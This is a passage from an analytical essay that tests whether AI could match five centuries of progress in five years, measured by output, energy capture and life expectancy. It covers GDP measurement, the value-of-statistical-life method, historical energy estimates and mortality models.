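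The 2025 essay applies the same reasoning to AI. In its example, there is at first one good, and its production grows by 2% a year. Then a technical advance automates all production and makes a second good possible. The value people get from the two goods is ln *x₁* + *x₂*, so each doubling of the first good halves the value of one more unit of it, while another unit of the second is always worth the same. For 14 years productivity grows by 30% a year, compounded continuously, and people put all the extra capacity into the second good. At the end of the 14 years, they consume 66 units of the second good for each unit of the first.

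After that, production of the first good doubles every year, while production of the second stops growing. The first good's share of spending stays at 1/67, so GDP grows by only 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented the second good, GDP would grow by 100% a year, but everyone would be much worse off.

Trammell's later essay models an economy in which production of each good accelerates until the good is free and unlimited, but by then its share of spending has fallen to zero. He compares this to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In the model, a good that will become free in *i* periods, where *i* is less than one, has a spending weight of −4*i* ln *i* and a growth rate of −1/(*i* ln *i*). The product is always 4, so GDP growth stays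 at 400% per period forever, even though one good after another becomes free.

He also thinks there is a strong argument for an explosion in GDP. If robots can make everything, including more robots, output can grow as fast as robots can multiply. Very fast reproduction is physically possible, since some octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. He therefore thinks a natural central case for a fully automated world is growth a million to ten million times faster than today's, although it could also be slower than today's. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. His median estimate for the peak growth rate is ten times the present one.

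GDP can also grow enormously without a matching improvement in people's lives. In the economy that only makes food, output grows by 5% a year forever, even though people soon get nearly all the enjoyment food can give them. If a scarce good such as beach access were holding down GDP growth, a government could raise growth by banning people from renting it, which would make them worse off.

Riedel objects that the surprising results come from the assumed tastes and have little to do with automation or new goods. The same slowdown occurs even when both goods are available from the start. Economists already know it as Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending. If so, AI gives us no special reason to expect GDP to behave differently than it has before. Riedel also expects some people to want things with no natural limit, such as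 exploring other galaxies, and their demand would keep GDP growing fast.

That is a good reason to doubt that GDP will stay flat after full automation, but it doesn't restore the link between GDP and welfare. If a few people with unlimited ambitions do most of the spending, GDP will mainly measure how fast they are getting what they want.

The five-century claim, as set out earlier, can come true only if output passes its test. In a world like the one in Trammell's automation example, the claim would be false even if AI had transformed everything else. A forecaster who thinks such a world is likely should drop the output requirement before publishing the claim.

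### Why GDP has tracked prosperity so far

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, defends GDP as a "pretty darn good baseline" for judging living standards because it correlates with many non-monetary things that people care about. *Beyond GDP* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) tested this with a broader measure of welfare that combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. Across countries, this measure was highly correlated with GDP per person, but the gaps between the two were often large. Living standards in Western Europe were considerably closer to American levels than GDP implied, and the emerging economies of Asia had caught up less than GDP implied.

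Trammell accepts this evidence. In any given year, people in countries with higher GDP are generally better off, and within one country, life is generally better in years and centuries with higher GDP. But he thinks that when comparing two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one in which GDP has grown more slowly.

He shows that the two can diverge, using a longer list of goods. Food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 2.5%, haircuts by 1.67% and so on, with each new good growing more slowly than all those before it. The only uncertainty is how many goods people will invent. A world with more inventions always has lower GDP growth but is better to live in, so ranking the possible futures by GDP puts them in exactly the wrong order. Yet at any moment the countries with higher GDP can afford more of everything, a bad harvest lowers both GDP and welfare, and both rise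 over the centuries. An economist in that world would therefore see all the correlations between GDP and welfare that we see in ours.

Trammell admits the example may seem rigged, since many recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown faster than old goods such as live music. He gives two reasons why more variety could still slow measured growth. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and producers often improve through practice, which they get slowly while they make little of a product. These reasons make his conclusion plausible, but he does not estimate how strongly GDP and welfare are correlated across possible futures, and he says people could hardly agree on which futures to include.

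*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that official figures are unlikely to miss AI-driven growth of 30% a year just because statisticians are slow to include new products and leave out free ones. This argument covers only measurement errors, whereas in Trammell's examples GDP growth is low even though statisticians have recorded every price and quantity correctly.

Trammell accepts that GDP correctly ranks distant periods within one history, so we can still conclude that the world is far richer than it was in 1500. But four more doublings might improve life much more than the last four did, or much less, which adds to DeLong's doubt that all doublings count equally.

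### What happened to the price of light

Even if tastes were as simple as the formula requires, statisticians would still need accurate prices. They mostly observe how much money people spend, and they divide that by a price index to estimate how much people bought. If the index overstates the rise in prices by some factor, the output figures understate growth by the same factor.

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1994) tested this with light, because illumination is the same service whether it comes from an oil lamp or a bulb. He worked out what a given amount of light had cost since Babylonian times and compared it with a traditional index of lighting prices. Since about 1800, the traditional index had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

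An ordinary index can go this wrong because it follows the prices of particular products. It can record changes in the price of a candle and later in the price of a bulb, but if statisticians simply link the two series, they leave out what people saved by switching from one to the other. Most of the gain in lighting came from such switches. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, the efficiency of British candles rose less than threefold between 1700 and 1900, while the efficiency of lighting as a whole rose nearly a thousandfold between 1700 and 2000.

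The true price of light in Britain has fallen about 16,000-fold since the 1300s, which means it has halved about 14 times. A million lumen-hours (a lumen-hour is a standard unit of light) cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in the prices of 2000. George Washington calculated that burning one whale-oil candle for five hours a night would cost him £8 a year, which BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* converts to well over $1,000 today.

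But light is a small part of the economy. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes an estimate by Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories that the world has spent a steady 0.72% of its GDP on light for 300 years. Nordhaus's correction raises the measured output of light by about ten doublings. Weighted by light's share of spending, it adds only about 0.07 of a doubling, or roughly 5%, to total output. The error in total output is therefore large only if many other goods have similar errors.

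Nordhaus explored how much real wages would have risen if price indexes had overstated inflation. Gordon (2021), in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*, reports that real wages rose 13- to 18-fold between 1800 and 1992 according to official data. The true rise would be 40-fold if the indexes had overstated inflation by 0.5% a year, and 190-fold if they had overstated it by 1.4%.

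The economist Charles Hulten argued that the higher figure could not be right. In Gordon's version of his argument, the figure implies that the median household in 1800 had 39 cents a day in 1992 prices, enough for only 1.3 pounds of potatoes. Gordon then extends the same error back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died. Even with no growth in official wages before 1800, a household then could have bought only 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day, yet the people in Bruegel's paintings often look overfed.

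Some price indexes must therefore have been wrong in the opposite direction. Gordon found one such case in the catalogues of the American retailer Sears. Clothing prices rose 7.6-fold between 1914 and 1993 according to the official consumer price index, but the price of the median dress in the catalogue rose 32.7-fold. Better quality does not explain the difference, since the older dresses had, if anything, finer fabrics and more decoration. When he compared dresses with similar features, he found almost no improvement over the period.

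A much larger study of the same catalogues reaches the opposite conclusion for consumer goods as a whole. Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink of MIT used language models to extract product details from 5.1 million listings and estimate how much of each price reflected quality. Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026) reports their finding that American consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold by the standard indexes. This adds 1.9 doublings in 90 years, although only for goods and only in one country. The implied error is about 1.5% a year, slightly more than Nordhaus's higher figure, so it cannot have gone on for centuries either. A correction that suits American shoppers in 1950 cannot be right for households in Bruegel's time, because a household that spends nearly everything on food gains little from better lamps or radios.

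DeLong's fourfold allowance for new goods is within the range of these estimates, but nothing here shows that it is the right number.

### New goods and free goods

A new product has no earlier price to compare with its current one. Ideally, statisticians would start from the highest price anyone would have paid for it and count the drop to its actual price as a gain. Instead, they usually start from the first price they observe, which leaves the gain out. The omission is largest for products that are free from the start, as a lot of software is.

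One remedy is to ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up a product. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) did this in choice experiments designed to reward honest answers, and added the results to welfare growth. Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year, and better smartphones added about 0.63. The smartphone figure is large for one product, at about a third of normal growth in the richest economies.

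*What is Generative AI Worth?* applies the same idea to AI chatbots in the United States. In March 2026, users would have needed to be paid an average of $124.50 to give them up for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The total came to $172 billion a year, roughly half a per cent of American GDP. The median user would have needed only $11.40 for the month, so a minority who valued chatbots very highly account for most of that total.

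Adjusting for quality can also exaggerate growth. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimates that quality-adjusted "AI GDP" grew by more than 2,500% in 2024 and again in 2025. That is about 4.7 doublings a year, more than world income per person has had over the whole period since 1500. Little of this growth appears in national GDP, because the price of a given level of AI ability falls almost as fast as output rises. But the Conversable Economist, an economics blog, points out that beyond some point users may care less about extra speed and power, so twenty times as much AI may not be worth twenty times as much to them.

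Trammell thinks perfect surveys of this kind would solve the usual problem of new goods. But GDP would still be inconsistent, because the weights it uses to combine the gains depend on the order in which things happened.

### The choice test between 1500 and now

One can compare two eras by people's preferences instead of by adding up goods. One can ask how much someone alive today would have to receive to accept life in 1500, or how much a person of 1500 would pay for life today. Both amounts measure the same change. For a small change, such as slightly better weather, they are nearly equal, but for a change as large as this one, they can differ without limit.

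Output figures fail across long gaps because money can buy only what exists at the time. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell thinks it should be uncontroversial that a typical person would prefer enough of the goods available in London in 2025 to unlimited amounts of those available there in 1500. If the 2025 goods include medicines that the person is unwilling to give up, no amount of money would persuade them to move to 1500 and spend it there.

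A formula with invented numbers shows how the payment grows. Suppose living in 1500 has a value of 10*m*/(*m* + 1), where *m* is a person's income as a multiple of the average at the time. Life on an average income then scores 5. If ordinary life today scores 9, someone would need 9 times the average income to accept living in 1500. If it scores 9.9, they would need 99 times the average, and if it scores 9.99, they would need 999 times. If it scores 10 or more, no income would be enough, because life in 1500 scores below 10 at any income.

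The person of 1500, by contrast, can offer only what they have. The average income then was about twice what people needed to stay alive, so an average person could have given up only about half of it. Even great wealth only raises this limit. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, quotes an example from a paper by Trammell and the economist Charles Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics would probably cure today. He might have given his whole fortune for the medicine, but he could not have given more.

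The answers also depend on more than living standards. Someone today might refuse any sum to leave their family, and a devout villager of 1500 might refuse any sum to live in a modern city. So the choice test is better for showing that a comparison has no single answer than for producing a number. The claim that people in 2050 would never agree to return to 2025 is much weaker than it sounds, because one indispensable new medicine might be enough to make it true.

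### Inferring welfare from what people pay to avoid death

In *When GDP Misleads* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Trammell and Jones propose a way to avoid the problem. They infer how much people value their lives as a whole from what they pay to avoid small risks of death. That payment is usually measured by the value of a statistical life (VSL). If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year, the VSL is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million.

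Let *W* be lifetime utility, the value a person places on the rest of their life, with death counted as zero. A small extra risk *d* of dying costs them *d* × *W*. Paying *x* dollars to avoid it costs them *x* × *u′*, where *u′* is the marginal utility of money, the value to them of one more dollar. The most they will pay is the amount that makes these two costs equal:

x × u′ = d × W, so VSL = x/d = W/u′, and W = VSL × u′

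Nobody can observe *u′* directly, but saving reveals how fast it changes. A dollar saved becomes 1 + *i* dollars next year, where *i* is the interest rate, and people value next year's utility slightly less than this year's, by a discount rate *ρ*. If they are saving the amount that suits them best, a dollar spent now is worth as much to them as 1 + *i* dollars spent next year. So *u′* grows by about *ρ* − *i* a year, and it falls when the interest rate is above the discount rate. (The risk of dying before next year drops out if savers can buy fairly priced annuities, which pay them a higher return to make up for it.) Since *W* is the product of VSL and *u′*, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

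growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The formula needs no price index or list of goods. New medicines, cleaner air and more freedom all raise *W* if they make people more eager to stay alive. The formula also works with amounts that aren't adjusted for inflation, because inflation raises both the VSL and the interest rate and so cancels out.

Trammell and Jones gave the following results for the United States in slides from March 2026, using a discount rate of 1% throughout.

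| Period | Growth of VSL, % a year | Interest rate, % | Growth of lifetime utility, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

If the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 2.3% a year, lifetime utility was about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. If the VSL instead rose in proportion to income, lifetime utility increased about fivefold. The standard method gives only about a twofold increase. It uses a fixed formula in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so it accounts for more of the same goods but not for better ones.

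These results depend heavily on the interest rate. Over 84 years, each extra percentage point divides the final figure by about 2.3. The main calculation uses the rate on short-term US government debt (Treasury bills) plus one percentage point, because investors accept a lower return on such safe and convenient assets. The table uses the version in which the VSL rises in proportion to income.

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
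|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point (main calculation) | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | about 1 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

A plausible-looking change in one input therefore turns a fivefold improvement into a fall of more than half. The discount rate matters just as much. In his earlier essay on the method, Trammell found a 36-fold rise by 2024 with a discount rate of 2%, but less than a sevenfold rise with a rate of zero. Economists also disagree about how fast the VSL has grown.

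The decline after 1980 is hard to believe. At −0.5% a year, it implies that American lives lost about a fifth of their value between 1980 and 2024, while the internet and smartphones arrived. A break in the data is a more likely explanation. The figures for 1940 to 1980 come from a single study, by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, of the extra pay that young men received for dangerous work. The 2024 figure is the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for people in general. Trammell doubts that one can learn much from joining the two sources. The earlier figures are erratic too, with lifetime utility nearly tripling in the 1940s and then growing by only 1.1% a year in the 1950s.

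Even a reliable figure would have more than one explanation. *W* measures how much better people think it is to be alive than dead, so it also rises if they stop believing in heaven. The VSL can rise because workers become more aware of dangers they used to underestimate. Trammell treats the large gap between his results and the standard ones as slight evidence for each of these explanations, as well as for faster growth in welfare.

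The method can't be applied to 1500, because nobody has comparable data from then on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. It might be more useful for the years ahead. Trammell and Jones, quoted in Faster, Please!, suggest that the VSL may reflect benefits of AI that GDP misses. Over five years, an error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes the result by only about 5%. But the formula assumes that savers are right on average about how fast the value of money to them will fall. If AI made people rich much faster than they expected, interest rates set beforehand would be too low, and the formula would overstate how much their lives had improved.

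## Energy: how much power people command

Energy avoids some of the problems with GDP because it is measured in physical units. A kilocalorie heats the same amount of water now as it did in 1500, so comparing energy use across the two dates doesn't require a price index. On the best available estimates, energy use per person in the richest part of the West is about eight and a half times what it was in 1500, and the world average has risen roughly sixfold. Both rises are much smaller than the rise in output, partly because people now get more out of each unit of energy.

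### What energy capture counts

Energy capture covers food, fuel and materials, so it includes the grain a farmer feeds to an ox, the wood used to build a house or heat it, and the coal burned to generate a factory's electricity. The historian Ian Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, argues that every idea of prosperity depends on energy capture. People need about 2,000 kilocalories a day to stay alive, and they can build churches, hospitals or anything else only if they have a surplus.

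Food can account for little of the growth in energy use per person, because people who eat much more than 3,000 kilocalories a day for long become ill. Even a diet rich in meat takes only about 10,000 kilocalories a day, including the animals' feed. Nearly all growth beyond that has to come from fuel and materials.

### Estimates for the richest regions

The usual starting point is a set of six estimates that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971, running from early humans to the North America of his time. Cook gave no sources. When Morris gathered evidence for the last 16,000 years, he started from Cook's figures and asked how far each society differed from them. His own figures kept coming out close to Cook's, but because of this method they support Cook's estimates less than independent ones would.

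He works backwards from the best-documented dates. Good statistics exist for 2000. For 1800 he adds about 7,000 kilocalories from coal, 6,000 from food and animal feed and 25,000 from wood and other plant matter, for a total of 38,000. For earlier dates he looks for a figure that fits the ones on either side. In 1700, for example, people in north-west Europe cannot have captured much more than 35,000 kilocalories, because that would leave almost no room for the growth of industry and transport by 1800. The figure cannot have been much below 30,000 either, because trade and farming had expanded so much since 1400, when it was about 26,000. He settles on 32,000 for 1700 and 27,000 for 1500.

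*The Measure of Civilization* (Morris 2013) compares East and West using an index of social development with four parts, one of which is energy. At each date, Morris measures only the most developed part of each region, which he calls its core. The Western core was in Britain in 1800 and in the United States by 2000, while the Eastern core moved from the Yangzi delta to Japan.

| Kilocalories per person per day | 1500 | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 | Rise since 1500 | Doublings |
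|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western core | 27,000 | 38,000 | 92,000 | 230,000 | 8.5-fold | 3.1 |
| Eastern core | 30,000 | 36,000 | 49,000 | 104,000 | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |

He thinks his figures are probably within 20% of the truth. An error of that size in the figure for 1500 would change the count by about 0.3 of a doubling. As with output, most of the rise is recent. Only 0.5 of the Western core's 3.1 doublings came before 1800.

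### The world average

The test needs a world average. A series for the cores exaggerates the world's rise if energy use per person has grown by a larger factor there than elsewhere, and it has. The economic historian Paolo Malanima finds that regions differed only modestly while people relied on food, firewood and fodder, mostly because some places were colder. By 2016 the average person in the United States and Canada used 200,000 kilocalories a day and the average African 22,000 to 23,000. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, also guesses that a world curve would be less steep, since people outside the cores presumably captured less energy. That alone would not flatten the curve, because a region that captured half as much energy as the cores both in 1500 and today would have had the same proportional rise.

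Malanima puts the world average at no more than 10,000 kilocalories in 1800–20 and 57,000 in 2016. His figures cover less than energy capture does. The notes to his database in *World Energy Consumption* (Malanima, 2022) list food, firewood, fodder for working animals and modern fuels, so the figures leave out building materials and the feed of animals raised for meat. They also leave out windmills, watermills and sails, but these came to less than 1% of the total.

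Most energy statistics cover even less. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives 73 gigajoules per person for 2025, or about 48,000 kilocalories a day. This figure covers primary energy, which is energy as people extract it, before they turn it into electricity or petrol, and it includes only commercially traded fuels. Such statistics are fine for recent years but useless for long comparisons. According to Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *world energy consumption 1800 2000 results*, coal supplied 7 million of the 305 million tonnes of oil equivalent the world used in 1800, and plant matter supplied the rest. A series from 1800 that left out plant matter would start about 44 times too low and add about five doublings that never happened.

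Malanima's series begins in 1820, so a figure for 1500 requires an assumption. He believes that farming societies' capacity to do work did not grow substantially for thousands of years, which suggests using 10,000 kilocalories for 1500 too. Extending his 2016 figure to 2025 at the Energy Institute's growth rate gives about 59,000 kilocalories, a sixfold rise since 1500, or 2.6 doublings.

If the world average instead grew by 20% to 40% between 1500 and 1800, as it did in the two cores, the rise since 1500 is seven- or eightfold. Counting another 5,000 kilocalories of materials and feed at both dates would reduce the rise to a little over fourfold. *World energy consumption 1800-2000*, from the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, reports a 4.5-fold rise over those two centuries alone. The plausible range is therefore two to three doublings, and 2.6 is a reasonable threshold for the test.

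### Energy used and work done

People use energy for warmth, light and movement, and engineers call the part that provides these "useful energy". Only about a third of the world's energy supply becomes useful energy today, according to the Energy Institute. Power stations, engines and boilers lose most of the rest as heat.

Cars show how far the two measures can diverge. A petrol car turns 12% to 30% of the energy in its fuel into motion, and a typical electric car turns 77% of its electricity into motion. At 20% efficiency, a petrol car burns 100 units of energy to deliver 20 units of motion. An electric car needs 26 units of electricity to deliver the same 20. A fuel-burning power station of average efficiency (41%) uses 63 units of fuel to generate that electricity. If the electricity comes from solar panels instead, the statistics record only the 26 units, because they count solar power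 as 100% efficient. For the same journeys, switching from the petrol car to the electric one therefore cuts recorded energy use by 37% with the power station and 74% with solar panels.

Useful energy is the energy captured multiplied by the efficiency of its use, so the doublings of the two add up:

log₂(rise in useful energy) = log₂(rise in energy capture) + log₂(rise in efficiency)

Suppose that people in 1500 put a tenth of their energy to use, a figure invented for illustration. Efficiency has then risen 3.3-fold and useful energy 20-fold, which is 4.3 doublings, compared with 2.6 for total energy. The difference can be much larger for particular uses. Lighting has become nearly a thousand times more efficient, which adds about ten doublings of light that aren't included when we measure only energy.

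Computing is changing faster still. The energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency. Even so, data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those that specialise in AI used 50% more. More people are using AI, and they are using it for video, long reasoning and autonomous agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer.

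Efficiency cannot keep rising like this everywhere. If a third of all energy is already useful, eliminating all losses would only triple the useful amount, a gain of 1.6 doublings. Lighting had room to improve much more because candles and oil lamps turned almost all their energy into heat, but the best LED lamps are now within about a factor of two of the physical limit for white light. Computing is still much further from its limit.

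### Growing richer on the same energy

Energy capture works best for comparing societies that had little in common. It does not require deciding how many candles are worth one light bulb, and new products cannot make it inconsistent, as they did GDP in the string quartet example.

Energy supply per person is much worse at tracking recent change in rich countries. Between 2015 and 2025, it fell from 281 to 270 gigajoules in the United States and from 122 to 90 in Britain, according to the Energy Institute. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 168 to 157. These countries' economies grew over the same period.

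The world economy as a whole has also grown faster than its energy use. Rich countries moving their factories abroad can't explain this, because world totals include those factories wherever they are. Over the last 75 years, world output rose 14-fold and energy demand sixfold. The link used to be tighter. Malanima finds that between 1820 and 1913, each extra 1% of energy went with an extra 1% of GDP.

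Energy capture probably understates how much the world changed over the last half-century, and it may understate change over the next one by more. If solar panels replace coal-fired power stations, recorded energy falls by more than half for the same amount of electricity. A forecaster who still uses the energy test should say in advance which rule they will use to count energy.

### Six times today's energy

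To repeat the rise since 1500 within five years, the world would have to raise energy capture per person sixfold. The population would hardly change in that time, so total supply would also have to rise about sixfold. Traded energy would have to grow from 600 exajoules in 2025 to 3,600 (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules).

The extra 3,000 exajoules a year is about 29 times the world's electricity use in 2025, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). To add that much over five years, the world would have to increase its annual energy supply by an average of 600 exajoules each year, which is as much as its whole present supply. In 2025 it added 10 exajoules, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. Renewable electricity, the fastest-growing part,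 should grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours (3.6 exajoules) a year until 2030, according to the forecast summarised in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

A sixfold rise in five years requires growth of 43% a year. Solar power grew by 30% in 2025, and at that rate it would grow 3.7-fold in five years, so the entire energy system would have to grow considerably faster than solar does now. The five-year deadline makes the test so hard, because the same rise over 25 years would need only 7.4% a year, slightly less than the 7.8% at which world oil consumption grew before 1973.

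Data centres use little energy on this scale. The IEA estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. The Energy Institute puts the 2025 figure at 788 terawatt-hours. Either 2025 figure is less than half a per cent of the world's energy use, and the 2030 forecast is about a thousandth of 3,600 exajoules. AI could pass the energy test only if it led people, or machines, to use far more energy outside data centres.

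An annual supply of 3,600 exajoules is physically possible. It equals a steady 114 terawatts, and the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If solar panels deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, the extra supply would need about 2.4 million square kilometres of them, roughly the area of Algeria.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 114 terawatts comes to 0.22 watts per square metre, less than a tenth of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have already added. Solar power would add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Waste heat would become a serious problem if the sixfold rise were repeated. A second would bring it to 1.3 watts per square metre and a third to 8, well above the effect of today's greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide would be a problem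 much sooner. With the present mix of fuels, a single sixfold rise would increase energy emissions from 36 billion tonnes a year to about 215 billion.

### A brake on AI, or a test it need not pass

Current shortages support the view that energy will slow AI down. The IEA reports shortages of gas turbines, grid connections and memory chips, which it says have made its faster near-term scenarios for data centres less likely. Turbine factories and planning offices cannot expand as fast as orders come in. Money is not the main obstacle, since five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

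These shortages are good evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about a world in which machines do the building. If robots could make power stations and more robots, as in Trammell's case for explosive growth, today's construction rates would be a poor guide. Building would still take energy, however. Suppose a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make and install it. For supply to grow sixfold in five years, about 36% of all energy would have to go into building more supply. If the panel took two years, the share would be 72%. Growth this fast is possible in principle, but it would leave people much less of the energy for other uses during those five years.

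The opposing view is that AI can change the world without much more energy. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because the growth would be mostly in knowledge-based services in rich countries. Well-known uses of AI could also save more than 13 exajoules a year by then. But the demand estimate comes from a model in which AI makes workers more productive task by task. It is of little use for predicting energy demand in a world whose output has grown 18-fold, as the output test requires.

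Past experience suggests such a world would need much more energy. If energy use kept rising with output as it has over the last 75 years, an 18-fold rise in output would require seven times as much energy. If it followed the pattern of the last decade, when output grew by 2.7% a year and energy use by 1.4%, it would require four and a half times as much. For output to rise 18-fold in five years without using more energy, the energy used per dollar of output would have to fall by 44% a year. The largest fall in any year since 1965 was 3.3%, in 1980, after oil prices soared.

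That record comes from economies that mostly made and moved physical things, and an economy that grew mainly through software, science and medical advice might easily depart from it. A forecaster who expects that kind of growth should expect the claim to fail the energy test. The claim needs only four of the five dimensions, so it could still hold, but output, lifespan, institutions and everyday life would all have to pass.

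## Lifespan: how much longer people live

An economy run by AI could pass the output test, and perhaps the energy test, by building more machines, but passing the lifespan test would require changing human bodies. World life expectancy has risen from about 30 years in 1500 to 73 now, mostly because far fewer children die. So few children die today that another rise of 43 years would have to come almost entirely from keeping older people alive longer, and medicine has had much less success with that.

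### How a life table works

To calculate period life expectancy, which treats this year's death rates as permanent, demographers divide the year's deaths at each age by the number of people of that age, which gives the death rate *m*. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2017) gives the usual formula for the share *q* of people who die while passing through an age group *n* years wide:

q = 1 − e^(−n × m)

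For example, if 1.1% of people aged 20 to 40 die each year, about a fifth of those who reach 20 die before 40. Demographers build a life table by applying these shares to an imaginary group of newborns, one age group after another. The table below uses invented figures for a population with a life expectancy of 30.

| Age | Alive at the start | Die in this age group | Average age at death | Years lived by those who die |
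|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1,000 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 5–20 | 600 | 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 20–40 | 500 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 40–60 | 400 | 150 | 50 | 7,500 |
| 60 and over | 250 | 250 | 72 | 18,000 |
| All ages | | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |

The thousand people live 30 years on average, but only a tenth of them die between 20 and 40. The average is low because so many children die. Those who reach 20 live to 57 on average, and a quarter of all newborns reach 60. Many children also died in real populations. According to Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026), about 20% of infants die in their first year where life expectancy is below 30, and in the past only about half of children reached adulthood.

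Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in a particular year, which nobody can know for certain until they have all died. It is usually higher than period life expectancy for the same year, because death rates have kept falling. In an example from Our World in Data (2024), newborns would have lived 57 years on average at the death rates of their birth year, but they actually lived 69.

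### From about 30 years to 73

The best evidence for the sixteenth century comes from parish registers. English clergy began recording baptisms, marriages and burials in 1538, and historians can match baptisms with burials to work out how long people lived. For most of the next two centuries, the registers imply a life expectancy in the thirties. Babies who died before baptism often left no record, which makes lives look longer than they were.

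Where there are no registers, archaeologists estimate ages at death from teeth and bones. Infants' bones decay fastest, and the skeleton of a 55-year-old is hard to tell from that of a 75-year-old, so cemetery evidence can undercount infant deaths and misjudge the ages of older adults. Noble families often recorded births and deaths earlier than ordinary people did, but there were few of them and they lived unusually well. Even so, English peers did not clearly outlive commoners until the eighteenth century, which suggests that wealth gave little protection from infection.

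According to Muehlhauser's summary, historians think average life expectancy worldwide fluctuated between 25 and 30 years before industrialisation and probably rose slightly. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts it at only 32 in 1900, when several rich countries had already made large gains, so it was probably not much above 30 in 1500.

The United Nations estimates that world life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2024, according to the International Longevity Alliance's *Global life expectancy is rising once again* (2024). Rounded to 73, that is a rise of 43 years since 1500 if life expectancy was 30 then, or 48 if it was 25. About 41 of the 43 years came after 1900, so the rise in lifespan is even more recent than the rise in output.

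We can use the life table to estimate roughly how much of the rise came from more children surviving. Suppose 5% of people now die before 20, compared with half in the table, and the rest live to 77 on average. If we give the table's population today's child survival but keep its adult death rates, life expectancy rises from 30 to 54. If we instead start with today's population and bring back the table's child death rates, it falls from 73 to 40. Child survival accounts for between 24 and 33 of the 43 years gained, depending on whether we change child or adult death rates first, because a child who is saved gains more years when adults live longer.

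Gains among older people came later. According to a paper quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Most Gains in Life Expectancy are Now Realized Late in Life*, at the start of the twentieth century less than 20% of the added years of life in the United States and similar countries came after age 65, and now more than 75% do.

### Why the next 43 years are harder

The test measures the gain in years, so life expectancy would have to rise from 73 to 116. If the test used the ratio instead, it would have to rise 2.4-fold again, to nearly 178.

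Preventing more early deaths would add little to life expectancy. The gain from ending all deaths before 50 is the share of people who die that young, multiplied by the extra years they would live. If a tenth of the world's people die before 50, at an average age of 20, and the rest live to 79, the gain is a tenth of 59 years, or about six years. According to Our World in Data, fewer than half of the people born in England and Wales in 1851 lived past 50, but more than 95% of babies born there today can expect to. Ending deaths before 50 there would therefore add less than three years.

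The rest has to come from older people, whose risk of death rises steeply with age. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described the pattern in 1825, and *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits his formula to American men in 2010–2019:

m(t) = α × e^(βt), with α = 0.000058 and β = 0.085

Here *m(t)* is the yearly death rate at age *t*. It doubles every ln 2/*β* years, which is 8.2 years, from 2.2% at age 70 to 5.2% at age 80 and so on. Suppose that medicine halves the risk at every age. Since

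(α/2) × e^(βt) = α × e^(β(t − 8.2))

everyone now has the risk of someone about eight years younger, and the average life lengthens by about eight years. A second halving adds another eight. Adding 43 years takes 5.3 halvings, which would bring death rates down to about a fortieth of today's. An 80-year-old would then be as unlikely to die within the year as a 37-year-old is now.

Some researchers have reported that the risk of death rises more slowly after 80. If so, each halving of that risk would add a little more to lifespan. But *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes low death rates at the oldest ages to mistakes in the records.

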